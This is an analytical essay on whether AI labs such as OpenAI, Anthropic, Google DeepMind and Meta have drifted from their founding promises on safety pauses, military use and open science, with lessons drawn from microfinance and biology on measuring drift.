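When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders made it a condition of the sale that Google create an ethics board to oversee the technology and that nobody use it for military or intelligence purposes. Outsiders were no better placed to enforce these terms than they would have been to enforce a public promise. Google never published the agreement, and the founders, who had the most reason to insist on it, now worked for Google.

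Google never named the ethics board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Google was paying for the research, and DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019. The founders could have asked for firmer terms in 2014, when Facebook was also interested in buying DeepMind, but by 2021 they had little leverage except the ability to withhold their own work.

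### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, Google published a set of AI Principles in response to protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyze drone footage. The company promised not to pursue certain applications, including weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

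Google's pledge was fairly specific, and employees were watching, but Google could rewrite it alone. On 4 February 2025 it removed the whole list of banned uses. Hassabis, who had made a limit on military use a condition of selling DeepMind in 2014, defended the change with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They said that countries were competing for leadership in AI in a more complicated world, and that democracies should lead. Google now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which are much harder to check than a ban.

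The explanation is partly convincing, since someone who wants democracies to be able to defend themselves could reasonably support some weapons work. But it doesn't explain why Google also dropped the limit on surveillance, or why it didn't keep a narrower ban, for example on weapons that choose their own targets. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's old principles would have allowed some of that work, so dropping the limits suggests that Google wants the freedom to do work they ruled out, but is weaker evidence that it has done any.

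### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

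OpenAI's charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Few companies have promised anything so expensive, but OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough, and how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and outsiders can't show that it should have.

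This promise has become much harder to keep since 2018, when OpenAI had no shareholders. If OpenAI stopped competing now, it would have to explain itself to investors who paid for a share of its profits, and it would still owe cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars. These obligations make the promise less believable, even without any change to its wording. OpenAI could make it somewhat more credible by naming the labs it considers value-aligned and publishing its estimate of their chances of success.

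### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is much more detailed, and had been revised eight times by July 2026. In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, each with required safeguards, and promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". It said in a footnote that rivals' models being just as dangerous would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

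| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it couldn't meet the safeguards a model required | Not an excuse, except perhaps in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | When a model in training matched one whose required security wasn't ready | A footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without them |
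| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | Only for models that could largely automate AI research, and only in two situations | Determines whether the promise applies |

The middle versions also gave Anthropic more ways to avoid a pause. It could use interim measures, such as keeping a model on an isolated network, if they gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. If those measures failed, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though it thought this would rarely be necessary.

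The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ties the promise to "highly capable" models. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or would probably explain a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Once Anthropic has one or is about to, what it has promised depends on its competitors:

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
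- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic hasn't promised to delay at all.

The first situation is unlikely to last long, because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart. A single careless competitor rules out the second. That leaves the third, which is close to the one Anthropic said it was preparing for when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but if it doesn't, outsiders can no longer accuse it of breaking its word.

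Other parts of the policy have become stronger. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trustees more influence over a release than their power to elect directors does. The trustees can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing any of these rules.

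Anthropic has to publish each change by the day it takes effect, so it can't rewrite the policy in secret. Smaller changes can still go unnoticed. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights, from the attackers its next security standard had to stop. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and put the standard into effect later that month. Its reasoning for the exclusion was sensible, since it was mainly worried about large numbers of people misusing a model rather than one employee stealing it. But both changes relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have applied.

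### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the same week it dropped its general promise to pause, Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. It said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military lawfully uses a tool.

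Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could stop military contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

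The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, but the company told the court that the wider damage could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that gain when it refused. The refusal is therefore good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a large commercial risk to keep a limit.

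Eldar and Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government that the two labs responded differently partly because of their structures. OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its charitable parent, while Anthropic has no such parent and must justify the contract by its mission of safe AI. They also note that Anthropic's shareholders did not use their power to amend the Trust. But Anthropic could similarly have argued that the revenue would pay for safety research, and it often justifies its sales that way. Its leaders' convictions probably explain its response better than its legal form does.

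Anthropic could also have repeated the argument it made when it rewrote its scaling policy, that a less careful rival would take its place. OpenAI's agreement made that argument unusually strong, yet Anthropic still refused. One difference is that losing even a powerful customer wouldn't by itself stop Anthropic from building the best models, whereas a long pause in training might. The two limits were also short and specific, so employees would have recognized a retreat immediately.

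### The delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, describes several steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

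The delay went further than Anthropic had promised. None of the situations in its scaling policy clearly applied, and Mowshowitz had read its October prospectus as saying that the only step it would take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, not to slow down. Critics who expected Anthropic never to pause once it no longer had to were wrong, at least about a six-week pause. But Amodei didn't publish the standard that the company had failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell in January whether the company has met it.

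The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a six-week delay pushes dangerous AI capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

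Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are so close together. He and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. If the extra time prevents someone from stealing the model, it could matter a great deal even if the technology arrives only two days later.

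Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's result.

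Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Still, the promise of fourteen days is precise, and the evaluators inside the company may be able to check it. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and can end the experiment whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

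### Drift or learning

A lab should be able to change a promise that turns out to be mistaken. If it has learned something, it can say what, and the new promise should follow from that. A lab deserves more suspicion if it drops a promise just as keeping it becomes expensive and puts nothing similar in its place.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for its 2026 rewrite. First, it had found its danger thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for future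 models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The first reason reflects real learning, but it only supports better tests, or more caution when the tests are unclear. When Anthropic couldn't rule out danger, it had added safeguards and found the burden reasonable. The third reason is harder to accept as grounds for dropping the promise. If the necessary safeguards are impossible, a lab can build models that it can't make safe, and the 2023 policy called for a pause in exactly that situation.

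Anthropic's argument for abandoning its promise depends mainly on rivals "blazing ahead", as an executive put it to TIME, according to Semafor. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and it knew then that they might build dangerous models. One critic says employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in advance. People who joined Anthropic or defended it on that basis relied on a promise that the company later decided it couldn't keep.

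Mowshowitz reports that many close observers consider the rewrite a broken commitment, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. The second view goes too far, given the Pentagon dispute and the training delay. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is fairer in saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Still, each major rewrite has weakened Anthropic's promise to pause, while the rules on reporting and review have mostly become stronger. If Anthropic had made these changes only because it was learning, it would probably have found at least one reason to make the promise stricter.

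None of this yet shows mission drift at Anthropic, because new wording isn't a change in conduct, and the company's best-documented recent decision about training was to slow down. The case against Google is somewhat stronger, because its explanation would justify a narrower weapons pledge, but it adopted none. Showing drift there would still require evidence that Google has since done work the old pledge ruled out.

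Outside enforcement would make these arguments less important. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's worries about AI did not lead him to delay Anthropic's IPO. He argues that monitors like the ones Amodei compares to bank regulators have an effect only when a government can impose serious penalties. California has started to provide such enforcement with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek penalties if they don't follow it. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its scaling policy, so it can revise the policy without necessarily changing its legal duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

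## Open science as a founding promise

Outsiders can check a promise of openness more easily than most voluntary commitments, because they can see what a lab publishes. OpenAI put the promise in its name. But people who argue about whether it kept that promise often mean different things by "open".

### Four kinds of openness

A lab can publish its methods, so that others with enough skill and computing power can repeat the work. It can release its code, which saves them from writing their own. It can release a model's weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model. Or it can share the gains, for example by giving away patents or money, and keep everything else secret.

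A lab can publish its training methods without releasing its models, or the reverse. DeepMind published the training method for its Chinchilla model in 2022 but kept the model private, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models but kept most details of their training secret.

| Lab | Methods and code | Weights | Gains |
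|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish papers and code | Not mentioned in 2015 | Patents shared with the world; value "for everyone" |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Promised to work in the open | A policy from 2023, not a founding promise | No promise |
| Allen Institute for AI | Its usual practice | Its usual practice | Research for the common good |
| Anthropic | No promise | No promise | A general purpose of benefiting humanity |
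| Google DeepMind | No promise | No promise | A general hope that AI would solve other problems |
| xAI | No promise | No promise | No promise |

Keeping research private is mission drift only if the lab had promised to be open. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up the field. That policy also benefits Anthropic commercially, but it doesn't break a founding promise.

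### When biology became commercial

Biology went through a similar change from the 1980s, when universities patented more discoveries and companies paid for more academic research. In 1996, David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most federal funding for health research. Of the scientists with industry funding, 14.5% said their work had led to trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of the others.

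A survey published in 1997 drew responses from 2,167 university scientists, 64% of those asked. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and 9% had refused to share results with another university scientist. Scientists who were commercializing their own research had about three times the odds of delaying publication, while those with a research relationship with a company had odds only about a third higher. A personal stake in the results may therefore matter more than a company's money. But scientists with valuable results may both attract companies and have more reason to delay publication, and some delayed only to protect their lead over other academics.

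Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2007) asked whether patents discourage people from building on published science. They studied 169 articles in *Nature Biotechnology* whose authors had also patented the discovery. Patent offices usually grant a patent years after the article comes out, so Murray and Stern could compare citations to the same article before and after the grant. They used unpatented articles to account for how citations normally change with age. Citations fell by roughly 10% to 20% after the grant. Anyone could read the articles throughout, so publishing a method may not be enough to let others build on it if they can't freely use it.

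The race to sequence the human genome is the closest parallel to AI. The public project posted its data online within about a day. Celera, a company that entered the race in 1998, sold access to its data and restricted its use. The economist Heidi Williams (2013) studied 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first. The public project had covered them all by 2003, so Celera's restrictions lasted about two years at most. Williams still found 20% to 30% less later research and product development on those genes. She also found that research on a given gene increased once its sequence became public, which suggests that the gap didn't arise just because Celera's genes were less interesting.

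Bhaven Sampat and Williams later compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on genes and found that patents had no measurable effect on later research. One possible reason for the difference is that a patent at least discloses the discovery, whereas Celera's contracts limited who could use the data. An AI lab's unpublished methods are more secret than either, since outsiders can't even pay to read them. Celera also probably made the public project finish sooner, so commercial science can speed up a discovery while slowing others' use of it.

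### What OpenAI's founders told each other

The founders had reservations about openness before they announced OpenAI. Emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in June 2015 Altman expected ongoing discussion about which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The public announcement in December didn't mention the expected discussion or the planned bylaws.

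Three weeks after the announcement, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show, correctly, that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. But in the main text of its post, OpenAI cut the quotation just before Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". Musk had written in December that the announcement's whole purpose was to attract talented people. Some of those people presumably took lower pay partly because of a promise that one founder already expected to be temporary.

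This comes close to hypocrisy from the start, but Brockman was willing to say something similar in public. In March 2016 he drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term, might later hold back dangerous technology, and would always give away the benefits. The founders therefore seem to have planned an exception for safety and been fairly frank about it, but they didn't announce one for competition.

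Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, made that argument privately in January 2018. He warned Musk that a lab that published its research but couldn't compete with Google might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. The same day, Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing." He may have meant only that OpenAI preferred impressive demonstrations to conference papers, but OpenAI had publicly promised to strongly encourage publication.

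In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in the future. It did not cite competition with other labs as a reason to publish less.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first used the safety exception in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people could use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to give the field time to discuss the risks.

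OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, and its partners tested the models as it did so. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it released the weights.

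Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Publicity may have been part of the motive, but OpenAI had no product to protect, and it gave the model away within nine months.

OpenAI's leaders now think they were too cautious about GPT-2. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the concern "misplaced", though he credits it with leading to OpenAI's strategy of gradual release. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had already accused the company of rewriting this history. He worried that its new account favored releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Brundage has the better argument, since the absence of harm afterwards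 doesn't show that nine months of testing was a mistake.

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's method and size but sold access to the model instead of releasing its weights. It said that sales would pay for research, that few people could run so large a model, and that a controlled service made misuse easier to stop. The journalist Karen Hao, who had spent three days at OpenAI's office and done more than 30 interviews, concluded that competitiveness and the need for funding had eroded the lab's openness. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) quotes her findings.

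OpenAI stopped publishing its main methods when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's exam results at length but omits its size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The company did publish evidence that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, which is useful but hard to build on without the missing details.

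Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for OpenAI's change in approach to sharing research, Vincent reports in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He gave Fortune the same ranking, according to Kahn's *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* (2023). When The Verge asked why the approach had changed, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." That answer fits poorly with his 2016 email, in which he already expected the sharing to end.

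Fear of lawsuits may have been a third motive for keeping training data secret. Authors and artists were starting to sue AI companies for training on their work, and Sutskever didn't answer when The Verge asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. The secrecy also hurt safety. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI pointed out that users can't easily tell where a model will fail if they don't know what it was trained on.

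### Open weights and shared benefits

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), they have a permissive license and were trained using techniques from its most advanced internal systems. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that they stayed below its own risk threshold. Months earlier, just after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman had admitted that OpenAI was on "the wrong side of history" about open models. Competition can therefore push a lab to share its work as well as to withhold it. But as Goldman (2025) points out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, OpenAI still kept its most valuable intellectual property secret.

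OpenAI's secrecy about methods breaks no promise if "open" only ever meant sharing the benefits, but that reading leaves out the 2015 announcement's sentence about papers and code. It also depends on how well OpenAI shares the benefits. According to Fortune (2026), the company says it had planned to "share the benefits with the world". It once had a definite mechanism for this, the cap on investors' profits, but now points to the Foundation's stake and the free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. The free version benefits people, but it also attracts paying customers, and OpenAI can withdraw it at any time. Altman's 2026 principles promise wide access to AI but do not promise to publish research or release weights.

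### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind published heavily for years, and academic prestige helped it recruit. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a longer internal review. This is a loss to science, but DeepMind had never made openness part of its purpose.

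The lab's AlphaFold models, which predict the shapes of proteins, show a similar change. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 with its paper in 2021. When it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it offered only a web service. Scientists couldn't use the service to test how proteins would interact with most possible drugs, and DeepMind has a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, that designs drugs. After more than a thousand scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November and made the weights available to academics on request.

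Meta's laboratory did promise to work in the open, and from 2023 Meta also released the weights of its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in July 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing safety. By then Meta was also spending far more on AI and had more to lose by giving its best model away. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. Meta seems to have released weights for as long as that suited its business.

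Musk's xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, weeks after he sued OpenAI for abandoning openness. xAI released the weights of a Grok 2 model in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Old weights are useful to researchers, but a lab gives up little by releasing them.

### What the Allen Institute can afford

The Allen Institute for AI is more open than any of these labs. It releases the weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions of its Olmo language models, so that others can study how a model develops during training.

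Its funding makes openness easier. The institute has no shareholders who would lose money when a competitor copies its work. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia announced $152 million to support its open models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help, since it sells chips used to train models. But $152 million would cover only about three days of Anthropic's spending in early 2026 on computing for research and future models. The institute can be open partly because it doesn't try to build the most powerful systems.

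The genome project shows that open science can compete at the frontier if somebody pays for it. Governments and charities spent about $3 billion on it over 13 years, while Celera spent a few hundred million dollars. In AI, private labs have far more money than public ones, so the Allen Institute's survival is good evidence that a lab can stay open but little evidence about whether an open lab could lead the field.

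### Two arguments for secrecy

Seger and her co-authors give the fullest version of the safety argument. A very capable model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and train the model to do new harmful things, and the developer can't recall it. The developer can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors controlled access. Seger and colleagues conclude that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, though they think open-sourcing has mostly done more good than harm so far.

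This is a good argument for withholding weights, because a criminal with little money can use them, but a weaker one for withholding methods. A paper on how to train a frontier model mainly helps readers who can spend billions of dollars on computing, and most of them are rival labs. A lab that withheld methods because it seriously feared careless rivals would also hesitate to launch impressive products, since these show rivals what is possible and attract more money to the race.

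The commercial argument for secrecy is that if a rival can copy an expensive result for nothing, the lab that paid for it may not earn enough to continue. Secrecy can serve the mission indirectly by protecting the income that funds it. This is a respectable reason, but it's different from safety, and it could justify hiding almost anything a competitor would want.

### Dangerous or valuable to rivals

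One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a lab withholds what is dangerous or what is valuable to rivals.

| | Of little use to rivals | Very useful to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Any lab can afford to publish | Publishing costs the lab money, so secrecy suggests a commercial motive |
| Dangerous | Secrecy brings no commercial gain, so it suggests concern for safety | Both motives favor secrecy, so it reveals little |

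GPT-2 comes closest to the lower left, since OpenAI feared misuse and had nothing to sell. The Allen Institute similarly released Grover, a model that could write fake news, in stages, even though it normally released its work openly. GPT-4's weights belong in the lower right. The model's size and the number of chips that trained it belong in the upper right, because nobody can hurt people with those numbers alone, but a competitor could use them to plan. AlphaFold 3's restriction on drug molecules also looks commercial. So does DeepMind's six-month embargo, since a competitive lead can easily disappear in six months, but a dangerous method rarely becomes safe in that time.

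On this evidence, OpenAI's secrecy about its methods meets the conditions for drift better than its refusal to release its best weights. OpenAI had publicly encouraged publication, it has withheld the main methods behind its leading models since 2023, and its chief scientist named competition as the main reason. Someone who cared only about the founding mission might have kept GPT-4's weights private, but would probably have published at least the model's size and a description of its data. The strongest defense is that OpenAI needed the revenue to stay at the frontier, an argument labs use for most of their commercial decisions.

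The test is limited because outsiders can't see everything a lab withholds, and the lab itself usually decides what is dangerous. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to show further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific value. It didn't name them or set a date. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told The Verge that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone.

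A lab could make the test easier by recording its reason for each decision and setting a date to reconsider it. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2, when it promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months. If a lab later decides that a result is harmless and still keeps it secret, safety was probably not its main reason for withholding it.

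## How to measure drift from outside

A drift indicator is any observable quantity or document whose change over time people take as evidence of mission drift. A lab's publications are only one indicator that outsiders can watch. Researchers have used such indicators longest in microfinance, where lenders set out to serve the poor and critics suspected them of moving on to richer customers.

### Loan size in microfinance

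The usual indicator is average loan size, the total amount a lender has lent divided by its number of borrowers. Very poor people borrow very small sums, so a rising average may mean that the lender is serving fewer of them.

*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) tested for drift at 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. Rating agencies collected the data, which makes it more reliable than lenders' own reports. The median loan size was $332 after adjusting for local prices. Loan size did not grow over the period, and older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Income per head in developing countries nearly doubled in the same years, so loans shrank relative to income. Lenders also made more loans to groups and in rural areas, both of which tend to reach poorer people, but they favored women less.

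A few lenders may still have drifted, since this result is an average. Mersland and Strøm also found that loans were larger where profit per client was higher, as critics of commercial lending would expect. Loans were also larger where cost per client was higher, and this effect was stronger (0.85 against 0.54 on a common scale). A lender that wants more profit from each client therefore tends toward larger loans, but it can offset this by lowering its cost per client.

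The sample may not be typical. Lenders mostly sought ratings to attract outside money, so rated lenders were probably more exposed to investors than unrated ones, but they may also have been better run.

### Three reasons for a larger average loan

*On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) argues that a rising average loan size is ambiguous even at a single lender. Borrowers who repay on time often qualify for a bigger loan next time, so the average rises as they prosper. A lender may also take on better-off customers and use the profit to serve more poor ones (cross-subsidy). The lender has drifted only if the better-off customers crowd out the poor.

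Suppose a lender starts with 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $200 each. A few years later its average loan has doubled, for one of these three reasons:

| | Borrowers with $200 loans | Borrowers with larger loans | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | None | $200 |
| Clients prospered | 500 | 500 of the original borrowers, at $600 each | $400 |
| Cross-subsidy | 1,500 | 500 better-off newcomers, at $1,000 each | $400 |
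| Drift | 750 | 250 better-off newcomers, at $1,000 each | $400 |

Counting small loans would mislead an observer here, because the lender whose clients prospered has the fewest. Mersland and Strøm suggest looking at loans to new customers, which would show no drift at that lender because all its borrowers started at $200. But loans to new customers also grow under cross-subsidy. To tell cross-subsidy from drift, the observer has to know how many poor people the lender serves and whether the larger loans pay for the smaller ones. In Armendáriz and Szafarz's model, larger loans can pay for smaller ones only if better-off clients bring in more than they cost.

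Comparing lenders is no easier. Of the world's ten largest lenders in 2007, the four that named poverty reduction as their main mission made loans averaging $175, while the other six averaged $1,065. But all four were in Asia, and three of the six were in Latin America, where incomes are much higher. As a share of income per head, using figures for 2006, the gap was only 25% to 35%. Armendáriz and Szafarz therefore doubt studies that infer drift from the larger loans of commercial lenders.

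Loan size can also fail to reflect critics' main complaint. Compartamos, the Mexican bank whose listing caused a dispute, had an average loan of $450, well below the average for those six lenders, but its critics objected mostly to its interest rates.

### Rules for choosing indicators

The microfinance research suggests four rules for measuring drift elsewhere:

1. Fix the baseline before looking at the results, so that nobody can pick one to suit the verdict.
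2. Use several indicators, because any one of them can stay still while the organization changes.
3. Compare the organization with similar ones, and adjust for differences in their circumstances.
4. Name the most likely innocent explanation, and say what evidence would rule it out.

Revenue growth is a poor indicator of drift at an AI lab because sales may fund the mission or crowd it out. Larger loans are similarly ambiguous for a lender. The six indicators in this table are better, though a lab can game all of them.

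| Indicator | Where outsiders can find it | Possible sign of drift | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission wording | Tax filings, charters | A founding limit disappears | Keep the words and change the conduct |
| Promises | Dated policies, archived web pages | The lab loosens costly promises as they come due | Make many easy promises, or rewrite one before breaking it |
| Share of spending or computing on mission work | Accounts, leaks, company statements | The share falls as the lab grows | Relabel product work as safety |
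| Publication | Papers, code, model weights | The lab withholds harmless results that rivals want | Publish many papers of little commercial value |
| Lobbying positions | Letters to lawmakers, testimony, lobbying disclosures | The lab opposes rules it once asked for | Praise regulation in general and let a trade group fight the bill |
| Profit forgone | Delays, refused contracts | The lab stops making costly choices for the mission | Publicize sacrifices that cost little |

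Outside observers can track the few promises that would be expensive for a lab to keep, recording the old and new wording each time one changes. This is better than counting broken promises, which would treat a late report like an abandoned promise to pause training.

Lobbying against a bill can also have an innocent explanation, such as the bill being badly written. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed the narrower SB 53 a year later. After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A useful test is whether a lab that opposes one rule proposes another that would burden it about as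 much.

### Following the money

Spending figures have been some of the most misleading measures of drift, though they look more objective than mission statements. In its 2024 tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI's nonprofit attributed $7.67 million of its $7.78 million in expenses to its charitable program. Donors often judge charities by this ratio, and 99% looks excellent, but it covers only a nonprofit with one employee and leaves out the business, where OpenAI does nearly all its work.

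Changes over time can also mislead. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. They fell because OpenAI had moved its operations into the new for-profit arm, not because it had given up research.

The OpenAI Foundation's recent grants aren't a good guide to the lab's conduct either. OpenAI says they are for jobs, community programs, curing diseases and "AI resilience", and the grants could do a lot of good even while the company tests its own models less carefully.

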